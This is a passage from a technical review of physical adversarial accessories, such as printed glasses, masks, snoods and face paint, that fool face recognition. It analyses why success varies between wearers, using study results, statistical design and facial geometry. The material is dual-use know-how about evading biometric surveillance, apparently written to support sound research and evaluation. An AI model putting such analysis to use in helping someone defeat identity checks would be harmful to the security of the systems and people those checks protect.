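| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with white light, on | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Hat with coloured light, on | 68% | 76% | 57% | 65% |

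The snood with lines hid about four in five of these people in 2023, but a year later it hid only about one in four from the best system. So most of the people it had hidden were vulnerable only with the older software. Misses for the hardest white participant nearly halved, while misses for the others fell by about 20%. The tests in the two years used different sets of networks, so these counts are less reliable than the accuracy figures, but they suggest that the gap between individuals narrowed without disappearing.

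The most frequent false match also changed between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the systems most often misidentified white participants as one bearded Indian man, 55 times with bare faces and about 950 times with disguises. There were ten disguised videos for every bare-faced one, so disguises made him a false match about 1.7 times as often per video. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that he somehow has a "common face". In 2024, however, the most frequent false match was an Indian woman. The man's photograph hadn't changed, so a face that is often a false match with one set of networks need not be with another.

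Even with the same network, the outcome depends on who else is in the database. One of the 2024 systems identified 62% of white participants wearing the snood with lines when 39 people were on file, but only 20% when about 3,000 were. A partly covered face may still resemble its owner's photograph more than it resembles 38 others, but a closer match is more likely among thousands of strangers. Occasionally a larger database helps. If a wrong name narrowly leads the count of matched frames in a video, some of those frames may match added strangers instead, leaving the right name with the most matches. This may be why accuracy rose slightly for the hat with coloured light.

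The study gives some evidence that certain people are hard to recognise across many conditions, and much stronger evidence that a disguise's success depends on the combination of person and system. Its regression can't divide the variation between these two explanations because it includes the disguise, gender and ethnic group but has no term for the individual.

### From ordinary disguises to computed patterns

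Ordinary disguises can help measure how much harder each person is to recognise just because part of the face is covered, and identify people who are hard to recognise before any attack. They are less reliable for predicting who would benefit from a computed pattern, because disguises and computed patterns usually work in different ways.

In early laboratory tests, Petrelli and colleagues found that every successful disguise hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. A mask printed with a false nose and mouth left these visible and failed, which agrees with the poor results of the printed faces in the corridor experiment. But the adversarial mask in that experiment also left the eyes uncovered, and it hid nearly everyone. A person who is easy to recognize in an ordinary mask might therefore still be easy to hide with an adversarial one.

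Some ordinary disguises also work earlier in the process. With the most accurate 2023 combination for the snood with blobs, the system registered only six faces across all the white participants' videos, while bare-faced videos typically gave around 400. Petrelli and colleagues attribute such low counts to failed face detection. However, the counts also vary with the distance measure, so the system may have detected some of the missing faces and matched them to nobody. Either way, the snood seems to have left the system too little information to recognize the wearers, whereas a computed pattern usually misleads it.

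For the same reason, the progress between 2023 and 2024 doesn't show that newer systems resist computed patterns. A network can learn to recognise people from a small visible part of the face and still react strongly to colours chosen to mislead it. For example, the face paint of Borsukiewicz and colleagues also misled the newer TransFace network.

The most direct test would be to put ordinary and adversarial versions of an object on the same people and see whether both work best on the same individuals. Zolfi and colleagues collected the necessary videos, since each of their 30 volunteers wore the plain, printed and adversarial masks in the same corridor. But they pooled the volunteers in their published rates, so readers can't tell whether the one person identified in the adversarial mask was also the easiest to recognise in a plain one.

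## How to tell whether the wearer makes the difference

The eyeglass studies and the corridor test each included someone on whom an accessory failed. To attribute such a failure to the wearer, researchers have to show that it recurs when the same person is tested with other patterns, against other networks and on other days.

### Defining the wearer effect

It helps to work with odds. An attack that succeeds in 80% of images has odds of 4, because it works four times for every failure. If wearer $i$ has pattern $j$ on in front of network $k$ during session $s$, one can model the probability $p$ of success as

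$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + W_i + P_j + N_k + C_{ijk} + S_{is} + \beta x$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $P_j$ the strength of the pattern and $N_k$ the weakness of the network. $C_{ijk}$ covers effects specific to one combination of wearer, pattern and network, such as a pattern that happens to suit one face. $S_{is}$ covers what changes between a person's sessions, such as how the glasses sit, and $x$ stands for measured conditions like head angle and light. $W_i$ is how much better or worse than average the accessory works on person $i$ across all patterns, networks and sessions. For impersonation, the model also needs terms for the target and for the wearer-target pair.

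The wearer effect is the spread of $W_i$ between people, and its size can be given as a share of all the random variation:

$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}$$

Health researchers use the same ratio, the intraclass correlation, for people grouped by place. *Geographic Clustering of Cardiometabolic Risk Factors in Metropolitan Centres* uses it to measure how much of the variation in health lies between districts.

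Tripling the odds of success raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, but from 97% to only 99%, so a strong pattern is a poor test of differences between wearers.

A study that changes several things at once can't separate their effects. Sharif's thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, gives the order of the 2016 sessions. Each wearer tried to dodge the ten-person network in the second session and the 143-person network in the third, with a different pattern each time. If someone did badly in one session and well in the other, the cause could be the network, the pattern, the session or a particular combination of these.

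### Why 225 frames can be worth six

The 75 or so images that Sharif and colleagues took from each video are not independent, because they show the same face and the same print, with the glasses in much the same place.

The design effect measures how much this similarity inflates the variance of an average. With $m$ images per person and a correlation of $r$ between images of the same person, it is

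$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

*Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the design effect for patients who share a clinic as $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per clinic and $\rho$ is the correlation within a clinic. The same formula applies to frames that share a wearer. For three people with 75 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 74 \times 0.5 = 38$, so the 225 frames carry as much information as about six independent frames ($225/38$). At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 6.5 percentage points to about 40.

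Longer videos would barely help, because frames from three people with this correlation can never provide more information than $3/0.5 = 6$ independent frames. A single frame from each of 30 people would provide five times as much.

A correlation of 0.5 between two images from the same video is realistic, since the twelve impersonation rates from 2019 imply about 0.49. Such a correlation isn't evidence of a wearer effect, because the images share a pattern, a target, a network and a session as well as a wearer. In the 2019 results, the wearers' averages hardly differed despite this correlation.

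### One result per person

Counting each person once avoids this problem. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, the fabric mask hid 29 of 30 volunteers. The exact 95% interval for the true rate excludes any rate that would make a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5% likely. The lower limit is the rate $p$ at which 29 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$30\,p^{29}(1-p) + p^{30} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.828$$

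The upper limit is the rate at which 29 or fewer successes would have that probability:

$$1 - p^{30} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.999$$

So the true success rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99.9%, provided the volunteers resemble the people one wants to know about.

The interval can't show whether anyone is consistently hard to hide. Everybody might have a 1 in 30 chance of being identified on each walk, or the system might identify one person in 30 every time and never identify the others. Both would produce an average of one identification in 30 walks. A second walk in the same mask would help to distinguish the two cases, because the identified volunteer would have about a 3% chance of being identified again in the first case and would certainly be identified in the second.

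Zolfi and colleagues came close to running this check. Each volunteer wore the same adversarial pattern on a fabric mask and on a paper one, and the system recognised the wearer in 5.7% and 4.6% of frames respectively. If the same few people accounted for most of those frames both times, that would be good evidence of a wearer effect, but the published averages don't show how the frames were divided among the volunteers.

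### What the 2019 regression can show

Sharif and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to all the images from their physical tests to find out which conditions made an attack more likely to succeed. Their predictors were the angle of the head in three directions, the brightness, how far the pattern's colours were from printable ones, the network's architecture, and the number of people the network could identify (10 or 143). They also let the effects of angle and brightness differ between the two architectures. The model accounts for 70% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.70$).

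The table shows the factor by which the odds of success change for each degree away from a straight, frontal view.

| Head movement | VGG | OpenFace |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down (pitch) | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Left or right (yaw) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Tilt towards a shoulder (roll) | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.54 |

On VGG, ten degrees of pitch or yaw multiply the odds of success by $0.94^{10}$, or about 0.54. An attack that works in 80% of frontal images would work in about 68% of images at that angle. On OpenFace, ten degrees of pitch triple the odds and would raise the same 80% to about 93%. Three degrees of tilt would lower it to about 39%. Someone who nods a lot during the video could appear hard to disguise from VGG but easy to disguise from OpenFace.

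*Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the study, estimated a single effect of pitch for both architectures, with each degree multiplying the odds of success by 1.05. That estimate hid the fact that pitch had opposite effects on the two architectures. Averaging a wearer's results over several networks could hide a similar reversal.

A mixed-effects model includes random effects, terms for groups of images, such as those of one wearer or one video. Sharif and colleagues don't say which ones they used, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the random effects cover wearers, the 70% may include differences between people whose causes the model doesn't identify. If they don't cover individual videos, the model treats 75 similar images as nearly independent evidence, and its p-values are too small.

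The estimates suggest that something outside the listed predictors matters a lot. Taken at face value, the predictors give an attack on the ten-person VGG network at most about a 50% chance of success, but attacks on that network with the new method worked in 88% to 100% of images in the head-movement tests. The predictors also don't distinguish dodging from impersonation, although dodging worked much more often.

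The list contains no measurement of the face and no baseline confidence, so the regression can't test whether either explains the differences between wearers. The regression could also miss a weakness that affects only one person. For example, brightness had no significant effect overall, but the model assumes that light affects every wearer equally, and in the lighting test only the first author ever failed to dodge recognition.

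### When the failures drop out

Published rates also depend on which attempts the researchers keep. For each attack in the 2019 study, Sharif and colleagues generated 48 patterns and kept the one that did best digitally. They then scored that pattern on a new video, so the selection doesn't bias the result, but the rate describes a strong pattern rather than a typical one.

The 2018 version describes a more troublesome step, in which Sharif and colleagues kept the best 12 of the 48 patterns, then printed and tested some of these until one worked. The 2019 version doesn't mention this step, but 21 of its 24 success rates for the new method match those in the first version, so the step probably still affects many of them.

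Choosing a pattern by its result in the final test inflates the success rate. Suppose the success rates of different patterns are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One pattern chosen at random would average 50%, but the best of four would average 80% and the best of twelve 92%.

This kind of selection can also hide a difference between wearers. If each new pattern has a 60% chance of working on one person and a 20% chance on another, researchers who keep trying will eventually report a success for both. The difference would show only in the average number of patterns needed, 1.7 for the first person and 5 for the second. Sharif and colleagues report how many targets they tried, but not how many patterns they printed.

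Replacing failed targets likewise removes the hardest pairs of wearer and target, so the results understate how much impersonation depends on the pair.

### A design that separates the causes

A better experiment would have every wearer try every pattern in at least two sessions on different days, and run every recording through every network. If all the patterns do badly on one person in both sessions, that person is probably hard to disguise, while a pattern that does badly on everyone is probably weak. If just one pattern fails on a person both times, the cause is likely to be that combination of pattern and person. If it fails only once, the cause is more likely to be the session or chance. Wearers should put the accessory on afresh each time and try the patterns in random order, so that tiredness or fading daylight doesn't always affect the same pattern.

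Testing more networks takes little extra work because researchers can reuse the recordings. When Sharif and colleagues did this, 52% of the images that had fooled the 143-person VGG network also fooled the OpenFace network of the same size, but only 20% of the images that had fooled the OpenFace network also fooled the VGG network.

A pattern tailored to one person isn't meant for anyone else, so each wearer should have several patterns of their own and test each one repeatedly, as in the phone-screen experiment by Leonenkova and colleagues. For impersonation, all wearers should also try the same list of targets, with several patterns for each target.

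To explain a wearer effect as well as detect it, researchers would have to record possible causes. In each session they should measure the wearer's score with a bare face and with an ordinary version of the accessory. They should also measure the wearer's face, where the accessory sits on it, and the angle of the head in every frame. If the wearers differ because their bare-faced scores differ, adding those scores to the model should shrink the remaining spread in $W_i$.

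Three wearers are far too few to estimate how much people differ. If $W_i$ follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the value observed among three people, even if each person's $W_i$ is measured perfectly. With 30 people, the interval narrows to between 20% below and 34% above the observed value. Explaining the differences is harder still. Among 30 wearers, an observed correlation of 0.5 between a facial measurement and success has a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.73.

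Thirty wearers trying five patterns in each of two sessions would produce 300 recordings, fewer than the 429 that Petrelli and colleagues made for their test of ordinary disguises. The general international standard for biometric tests, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*, sets rules for reducing bias in data collection and analysis, but it doesn't cover people who try to subvert a system.

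### What simulated faces can replace

Some of this testing can be done in simulation. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, reconstructed 200 faces in 3D, each from a single photograph. They put adversarial glasses, masks and hats on them and rendered each face in 188 combinations of pitch, yaw and light, which gave 37,600 test faces.

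The simulated wearers all hold their heads at the same angles in the same light, so differences in head angle or lighting cannot explain why an attack works on one face and not on another. Researchers can also compute many patterns for each face, which would show whether an attack failed because of the particular pattern or because most patterns fail on that face. Testing that many patterns on real people would take many more hours of printing and filming.

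In this simulation, the glasses are part of the face's surface, so they never slip down the nose or sit too high. The software also has to infer much of the face's depth, because it reconstructs each face from one nearly frontal photograph. Any difference it finds between wearers would therefore exclude the effect of fit and may overstate or understate the effect of facial shape.

To check the simulation, Yang and colleagues had five volunteers wear printed glasses and try to impersonate someone else on CosFace, one of the networks from the simulation. The glasses worked in 65% of cases when pitch varied, 69% when yaw varied and 72% when the light varied. In the simulation, glasses computed on that network had reached 87%, 98% and 99%.

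The real rates were lower than the simulated ones, but the three conditions ranked the same, and the new method beat an older one both in simulation and in reality. This supports using simulation to compare methods. Comparing wearers would also require checking that the people who are hard to disguise in simulation are hard to disguise in reality. Yang and colleagues had simulated their five volunteers' faces to make the glasses, so they could have compared each person's simulated and real results, but they published only pooled rates.

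### Averages and the most exposed person

The average success rate of everyone who tries an accessory doesn't show how well it works for a particular person. For a door that opens by face recognition, one person who can reliably pass as an employee may matter more than that average. Someone who wears an accessory for privacy needs to know how well it works on their own face.

The person with the most extreme result may differ from the others only by chance. Suppose 30 people each make ten independent attempts to dodge recognition, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt. Although they are all equally easy to disguise, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will succeed seven times or fewer. Testing that person again on another day would show whether the low score was bad luck.

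Evaluations of face recognition systems rarely give results for each person. *FACESEC* classifies attacks by the type of change to the image, the attacker's knowledge, the goal, and whether the pattern is tailored or shared, but not by individual. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, held as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics, that tested entrants' recognition systems with 44,000 digital dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. It reports success rates for each team and type of attack, which ranged from 6% to 82% for the winning system.

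Tremoço and colleagues don't break down any of their results by identity, so we can't tell whether the successful attacks were spread over many people or concentrated on a few. If the test set contains several images of each person, they could find out by sorting the existing results by identity.

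## How firmly the system recognises the wearer beforehand

Before anyone puts on an accessory, a face recognition system gives some people higher scores than others. An accessory has to lower a high score more to prevent recognition, so it should work best on people whom the system barely recognises. Sharif and colleagues relied on this idea to make dodging harder when they tested their universal glasses on the photographs that the system recognised most confidently.

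### What the argument assumes

Suppose a wearer scores $s$ with a bare face and the accessory lowers the score by $d$. If the system's threshold is $t$, dodging succeeds when

$$d > s - t$$

The right-hand side is the wearer's margin. With a threshold of 0.35, three wearers might get these results:

| Wearer | Bare-faced score | Score with accessory | Margin | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
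| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Recognised |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Dodges |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Dodges |

Whether the accessory fools the system depends on both the wearer's initial match score and how much the accessory lowers it. Wearers A and B lose the same amount, but only B falls below the threshold, because B starts lower. Wearer C starts as high as A but also falls below it, because the accessory lowers C's score more.

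A person's baseline score can predict whether they will dodge recognition only if differences between people's baselines persist, the system applies the same threshold to everyone, and the accessory lowers every score by about the same amount. Systems normally use a single threshold, but an equal drop is doubtful.

Geometry suggests that high scores fall further. Suppose the accessory turns the wearer's embedding until its cosine similarity with the bare-faced embedding is $c$. If the direction of the turn is unrelated to the enrolment image, a bare-faced score of $s$ will drop to about $c \times s$. With $c = 0.5$, scores of 0.80 and 0.65 become 0.40 and 0.33, which halves the gap between the two people. In digital tests, the universal mask of Zolfi and colleagues lowered the average score from about 0.7 to 0.1. The same sevenfold reduction would turn 0.80 and 0.65 into 0.11 and 0.09, nearly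 closing the gap. This is only a rough guide, because a dodging pattern is designed to turn the embedding away from the enrolment image, but it suggests that baselines matter most when the accessory is weak.

In an identification system, the wearer also dodges recognition if someone else gets the highest score. If $r$ is the highest score among the other people, the margin is $s - \max(t, r)$. An accessory can therefore succeed by raising $r$ as well as by lowering $s$.

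### The distance to the decision boundary

The margin is measured in units of score, but an accessory changes colours in an image. How much colour change it takes to use up the margin depends on how sensitive the score is to those colours. For small changes, the least change that reaches the threshold is approximately

$$\frac{s - t}{\|\nabla s\|}$$

where $\|\nabla s\|$, the size of the gradient, is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the colours change. If one person has a margin of 0.45 and a gradient of 0.03 per unit of colour change, the boundary is about 15 units away. For someone with a margin of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.01, it is 30 units away. The second person has the lower baseline and is still harder to hide. With an accessory, only the part of the gradient that falls inside the frame or mask counts, so the ranking of two wearers could differ between glasses and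 a mask.

The estimate treats the score as changing at a constant rate. Sharif and colleagues point out that attacks which treat decision boundaries as straight do succeed, so the approximation has some merit. But an accessory makes a large change, because it replaces the colours of a whole region and hides the skin underneath. The smallest change that would fool the system may also be impossible to print, or may stop working when the head turns. The formula also fails when a photograph is compared with an exact copy of itself. The similarity is then at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the estimated distance is infinite, even though attacks can succeed from that starting point.

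A computer can also measure the distance by trial. In *RobFR*, Yang and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the size of a digital perturbation to find the smallest that changed the decision for each pair of photographs. They report the median size for each network. Comparing the values for individual pairs would show whether those with a higher starting similarity needed larger perturbations, at least for attacks that can alter every pixel.

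Their comparison of networks gives one reason for caution. ArcFace and CosFace recognise faces very accurately, but they were not much harder to attack than less accurate networks. So a system that recognises people better in general doesn't necessarily take a much larger change to fool. The same may or may not be true of people whom one system recognises better than others.

### Why 99% can hide a small margin

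A classifier reports probabilities, and these are a poor guide to the margin once they get close to 100%. With only two people on file, the probability of the correct person depends on the gap $g$ between the two raw outputs:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 15 gives 99.99997%. Most papers would round both to "over 99%". If an accessory reduces each gap by 8, the first wearer's probability drops to 5% and the second's stays at 99.9%. Two people with apparently identical baselines can therefore get opposite results from the same reduction.

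Researchers who compute attacks often avoid this problem by working with the raw outputs. Sharif and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that does so. For systems that compare embeddings, *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* (2022) proposes a confidence measure based directly on the margin. For an accepted match it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - t}{2(1 - t)}$$

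With a threshold of 0.35, a score of 0.80 gives 85% and a score of 0.65 gives 73%. The measure rises steadily with the score, so people with different scores don't all end up near 100%.

Success rates have a similar weakness. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, studied digital alterations that people can make to their photographs before posting them online. They ran the same altered photographs through two kinds of preprocessing, one that shrinks the whole picture and one that aligns and crops the face. Alignment raised the average similarity to the original photograph by about 0.03 to 0.04, whatever the strength of the attack. The effect on the dodging rate varied much more:

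| Strength of the attack | Dodging rate without alignment | Rise in similarity with alignment | Fall in dodging rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 3% | 0.030 | 3 points |
| Medium | 60% | 0.037 | 22 points |
| Strongest | 96% | 0.028 | 5 points |

The same should apply to differences between wearers. If one wearer's score is 0.03 higher than another's, their success rates might differ by 20 percentage points with a medium-strength pattern and hardly at all with a very weak or very strong one.

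Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that researchers often copy their thresholds from earlier papers. At these thresholds, a system should accept about 1% of pairs of different people as the same person. It does for aligned faces, but it accepts 2.3% to 5.4% for whole photographs, so the thresholds are too low for those. A threshold that is too low exaggerates everyone's margin and makes dodging look harder than it is.

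### The third author's two baselines

In their 2016 eyeglass study, Sharif and colleagues report that when the third author wore the glasses, the probability assigned to his true identity fell from 1 to 0.01 on the ten-person network and from 0.85 to 0.03 on the 143-person network. The final probability was lower on the network that had recognised him more firmly beforehand.

Converting the probabilities back into score gaps makes the comparison fairer. For any number of people, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the gap between one person's raw output and the combined outputs of everyone else. On the larger network, the glasses lowered his gap from 1.7 to -3.5, a drop of 5.2. On the ten-person network, his gap started at 5.3 or more, because his probability rounded to 1.00, and fell to -4.6, a drop of at least 9.9. A drop of only 5.2 there would have left him with a probability of at least 52%, and the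 network would still have identified him.

So the glasses reduced the probability almost twice as much where the baseline was higher, which contradicts the prediction of an equal drop. These figures are rough because they come from average probabilities, not from the gaps in individual images. He also wore a different pair of glasses for each network. Each search for a pattern ran for a fixed number of rounds, even after the network's decision had changed, so the final probabilities partly reflect how far each search got.

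The comparison that matters most for the wearer effect can't be made, because Sharif and colleagues don't give a separate baseline for the first author, whose glasses failed on the ten-person network. He might have started with a much larger gap than the other two or with the same one.

### Few direct tests

Hardly anyone seems to have compared each wearer's bare-faced recognition score with how well an accessory then works on that person, though several studies have come close.

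In most of their tests, Parlayıcı and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its own unaltered copy, as is common in research on protecting photographs. This gives everyone a baseline of exactly 1 and, on a given network, the same margin. Any differences in success must come from the size of the drop, so these tests can't show whether baselines matter. The researchers also compared the altered photographs with other photographs of the same people. Those baselines differ, so sorting the results by baseline would be a useful test of whether baselines matter in digital attacks.

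In a face-paint study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues took 1,120 photographs of 20 volunteers, with bare faces and with three painted patterns. Ten networks recognised the bare faces with an average accuracy of 99.5%. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the most effective computed pattern reduced it to 80.2%. With that computed pattern, accuracy ranged from 49% on one version of FaceNet to 97% on a small residual network.

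The paint moved the typical similarity score towards the threshold but often not past it. Because scores ended up on both sides of the threshold, differences in the volunteers' bare-faced scores should have a visible effect. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues compare patterns and networks, not each volunteer's scores with and without paint.

Several volunteers said their phones wouldn't unlock while they were wearing the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a particularly strict threshold, which would leave everyone with a smaller margin. But these are informal reports, and Face ID uses infrared light and depth measurements, so the paint may have affected it differently.

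Petrelli and colleagues' tests of ordinary disguises provide some indirect support, because the white participant who was hardest to identify with a bare face remained among the hardest to identify in disguise. But that is only one person, and the disguises had no computed pattern.

A direct test would need two bare-faced recordings of each person, one to measure the baseline and the other to measure the drop. If researchers use the same recording for both, an unusually good recording raises both numbers, and high baselines will seem to cause large drops. With separate recordings, such accidents cancel out across people. Researchers could then plot each person's score with the accessory against their baseline. If people who start 0.10 apart also end about 0.10 apart, the accessory lowers everyone's score by about the same amount. If they end up with nearly the same score, the baseline is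 of little use for predicting who will evade recognition.

### Was the first author hard to disguise because he wore glasses?

Sharif and colleagues suspected that the ten-person network had come to associate glasses with the first author, its only glasses wearer. Such an association could arise in the network's last layer, which scores each person by adding up facial features with a separate set of weights. If glasses appear only in the first author's photographs, the features that respond to glasses would raise his score whenever anyone put on frames. For him to dodge recognition, the printed pattern would first have to cancel that increase. For the other two, the increase in his score would make dodging easier.

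The design of the two networks makes this plausible. They share the layers that extract features, so any photograph of the first author produces the same features in both. Since his glasses failed on only one network, the cause must lie in the final layers, the patterns or the sessions. If some of the 140 celebrities in the larger network's training set wore glasses, glasses would have been a weaker sign of the first author to that network.

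If wearing glasses did make the network more likely to identify someone as him, he should also have been an easy target for others wearing them. The second author did pass as him in 88% of images, but the third author passed as Milla Jovovich equally often on the same network. When the target's probability had to reach 0.85, the second author succeeded in 75% of images and the third in 48%, but the two attempts involved different people and patterns.

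The 2016 digital tests count against the explanation. Frames of the original size let the first author dodge the small network, so any association with glasses was weak enough for a digital pattern to overcome.

The 2019 results are a bigger problem. Adding training photographs with drawn-on glasses should have stopped the networks from associating glasses with one person, yet the old method failed for the first author on more networks than before. Some of the association may have survived because drawn-on frames lack the reflections and shadows of real ones, but it is hard to see why the association would have become stronger.

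He may instead have had an unusually large margin with a bare face. A person with a large margin needs a better pattern, so any problem with the printing, the fit or the older search for patterns would have mattered more for him.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed volunteers who normally wear glasses with and without their glasses. Average accuracy was 1.88 percentage points higher with the glasses on, and the increase appeared on every network except the two versions of FaceNet. Glasses may help a network identify their owner, or they may simply cover some of the paint.

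Researchers could settle the question by changing who wears glasses in the training photographs. They would train one version of the network with glasses only on the first author, another with glasses only on the second author, and a third with glasses on nobody. They would then make several patterns for each person on each version. If the difficulty moves from the first author to the second along with the glasses, the conjecture is right. If it stays with the first author, the cause must be something else about his face or the way the frames fit him. The experiment would take fairly little computation, because only the final part of the network has to be retrained.

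An even simpler check would be to draw ordinary glasses on everyone's photographs. If the conjecture is right, the first author's score gap should grow, and in many of the resulting errors the system should mistake someone else for him.

### Enrolling people with accessories on

If glasses in the training photographs did make the first author harder to disguise, an operator could try storing photographs of each person both bare-faced and wearing ordinary glasses or a plain mask. A new image with an accessory would then have a more similar stored image to match.

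Adding masked images at enrolment raises the baseline for ordinary accessories. With a threshold of 0.35, the masked images that Zolfi and colleagues added would have increased the typical margin above the threshold in a plain blue mask from 0.05 to 0.20. An accessory that evades recognition mainly by covering the face would then lose much of its effect.

A computed pattern is harder to counter. The extra training photographs in the 2019 eyeglass study had the same purpose as enrolment with glasses. The second and third authors still dodged recognition in most images with the old method. The first author could no longer dodge the large VGG network at all, but other changes between the two studies could explain that.

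Storing more images also gives strangers more chances to match. Two people in the same style of mask may look more alike than they do without it, so the operator might have to raise the threshold to prevent false matches. That would shrink the margin again for everyone, including people with bare faces.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

The argument from baselines also assumes that some people are consistently hard to recognise. Researchers in biometrics have studied this question since the 1990s, and they sort people into types named after animals. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, defined the types for systems that recognise speakers by their voices:

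| Animal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sheep | The system recognises them well, as it does most people |
| Goats | The system often fails to recognise them |
| Lambs | Other people are easily mistaken for them |
| Wolves | They are easily mistaken for other people |

Goats matter most for dodging, because they should have small margins, while wolves and lambs matter for impersonation. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) describes computer-generated faces meant to match a large part of the population. Some researchers call these faces artificial wolves.

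Doddington and colleagues tested whether speakers differ in these ways, using recordings of women from a large evaluation of speaker recognition. Among 39 speakers with at least five test recordings each, average scores differed by more than chance would explain. The quarter of speakers who were most like goats accounted for 75% of the missed recognitions. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the data contained only 535 comparisons of a speaker with herself, which would give about five misses at the 1% miss rate used. The ranking also used the same recordings as the count of misses, so speakers with low scores were bound to rank as goats.

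They also found no sign that goats were especially likely to be lambs or wolves. A person can score poorly against their own recording without resembling anybody else. They think people probably lie on a continuous scale rather than in separate animal groups. Some of the differences might come from the type of phone a person usually uses rather than from their voice. In face recognition, a poor enrolment photograph could have a similar effect.

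Later researchers added types based on both kinds of score. "Worms" match themselves poorly and other people well, while "phantoms" match nobody well, including themselves. A worm should be the easiest person to hide from an identification system, because someone else's score is already close to their own. A phantom might dodge just as easily, but the system would be more likely to label them unknown.

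There is some evidence of such types among faces. Wittman (2006), in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, found them in a standard collection of face photographs, but with only one recognition method, which is now very old. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), which used the more recent ArcFace network, found lower scores among men whom software had labelled male in some photographs and female in others. These men may be harder to recognise, or their photographs may vary more.

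How long a person keeps the same type is less certain. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) examined how distinctive 198 people looked to four recognition systems, or roughly how unlike a lamb each person is. Scores from two sessions with good frontal photographs had a correlation of 0.68 on the best system and 0.43 on the worst. Even 0.68 means one session accounts for less than half of the variation in the other ($0.68^2 = 0.46$). When the second photograph came from one of two surveillance angles, the best system's correlation fell to about 0.1. An earlier study reported correlations of at least 0.92 for police photographs, so people's rankings may be much more stable when the pictures are consistent. All of these systems predate current networks, and a test of goats might give different results.

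*The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) argues that a person's type depends on the threshold the operator sets. A person with a score of 0.50 would be a goat at a threshold of 0.60 and a sheep at 0.30. Raw scores don't depend on the threshold, and researchers now have enough of them to separate lasting differences between people from differences between photographs. *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* used statistical models to do this with 147,784 police photographs of 18,007 people, though its purpose was to measure the effect of age.

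Whether goats are easier to disguise depends on why the system misses them. If their scores are always low, they have a small margin and should dodge more easily. But a person can also be a goat because their scores vary a lot. Suppose two people both average 0.65 and the threshold is 0.35. The steady person's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the variable person's have one of 0.15. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the accessory takes the same amount off each one, the share of images in which each person goes unrecognised would be:

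| Drop caused by the accessory | Steady person | Variable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.45 | 99.9% | 84% |

Without an accessory, the person whose scores vary more is the goat, the one the system more often fails to recognise. A weak accessory hides that person more easily. A strong one hides them less easily, because some of their images still score well above average. In the voice data, Doddington and colleagues found that people's average scores differed, but they found no clear differences in how much the scores varied. If the same is true of faces, goats should usually be easier to disguise. But nobody seems to have identified the goats in a group and then given them an adversarial accessory to wear.

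## Facial geometry, fit and placement

Whether an accessory fools face recognition depends on the person's bare-faced score and how much the accessory lowers it. The size of that drop may depend on how the accessory sits on the person's face. Printed glasses have a fixed physical size, but the recognition network processes pixels, and the same glasses can produce quite different pixels on two people.

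### From millimetres to pixels

The wearer's nose and ears hold the glasses in place, and the camera records the face and glasses together. The system then finds the eyes and scales the whole picture, glasses included, until the eyes are a fixed number of pixels apart. This cancels out the distance from the camera, but also the real size of the face.

If alignment puts the eyes $E$ pixels apart, frames that are $w$ mm wide on a person whose pupils are $d$ mm apart will have a width in pixels of

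$$w \times \frac{E}{d}$$

Suppose the eyes end up 60 pixels apart and two people wear the same 140 mm frames:

| | Pupils 58 mm apart | Pupils 70 mm apart |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the frames | 145 pixels | 120 pixels |
| Distance from the middle of the frames to a spot 60 mm away | 62 pixels | 51 pixels |
| Printed surface that goes into one pixel | 0.93 mm² | 1.36 mm² |

The pattern covers about 31% less of the picture on the second person, because area changes with the square of the width ($1 - (58/70)^2 = 0.31$). The coloured spots also move inwards relative to the eyes, and fine details blur together more. Neither wearer is unusual, since adults' pupils are about 63 mm apart on average and the great majority fall between 50 and 75 mm.

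The example leaves out depth. Glasses sit closer to the camera than the eyes do, so they look slightly larger than the formula predicts. Frames 15 mm in front of the eyes look about 3% wider at half a metre and less than 1% wider at two metres. This affects both wearers about equally.

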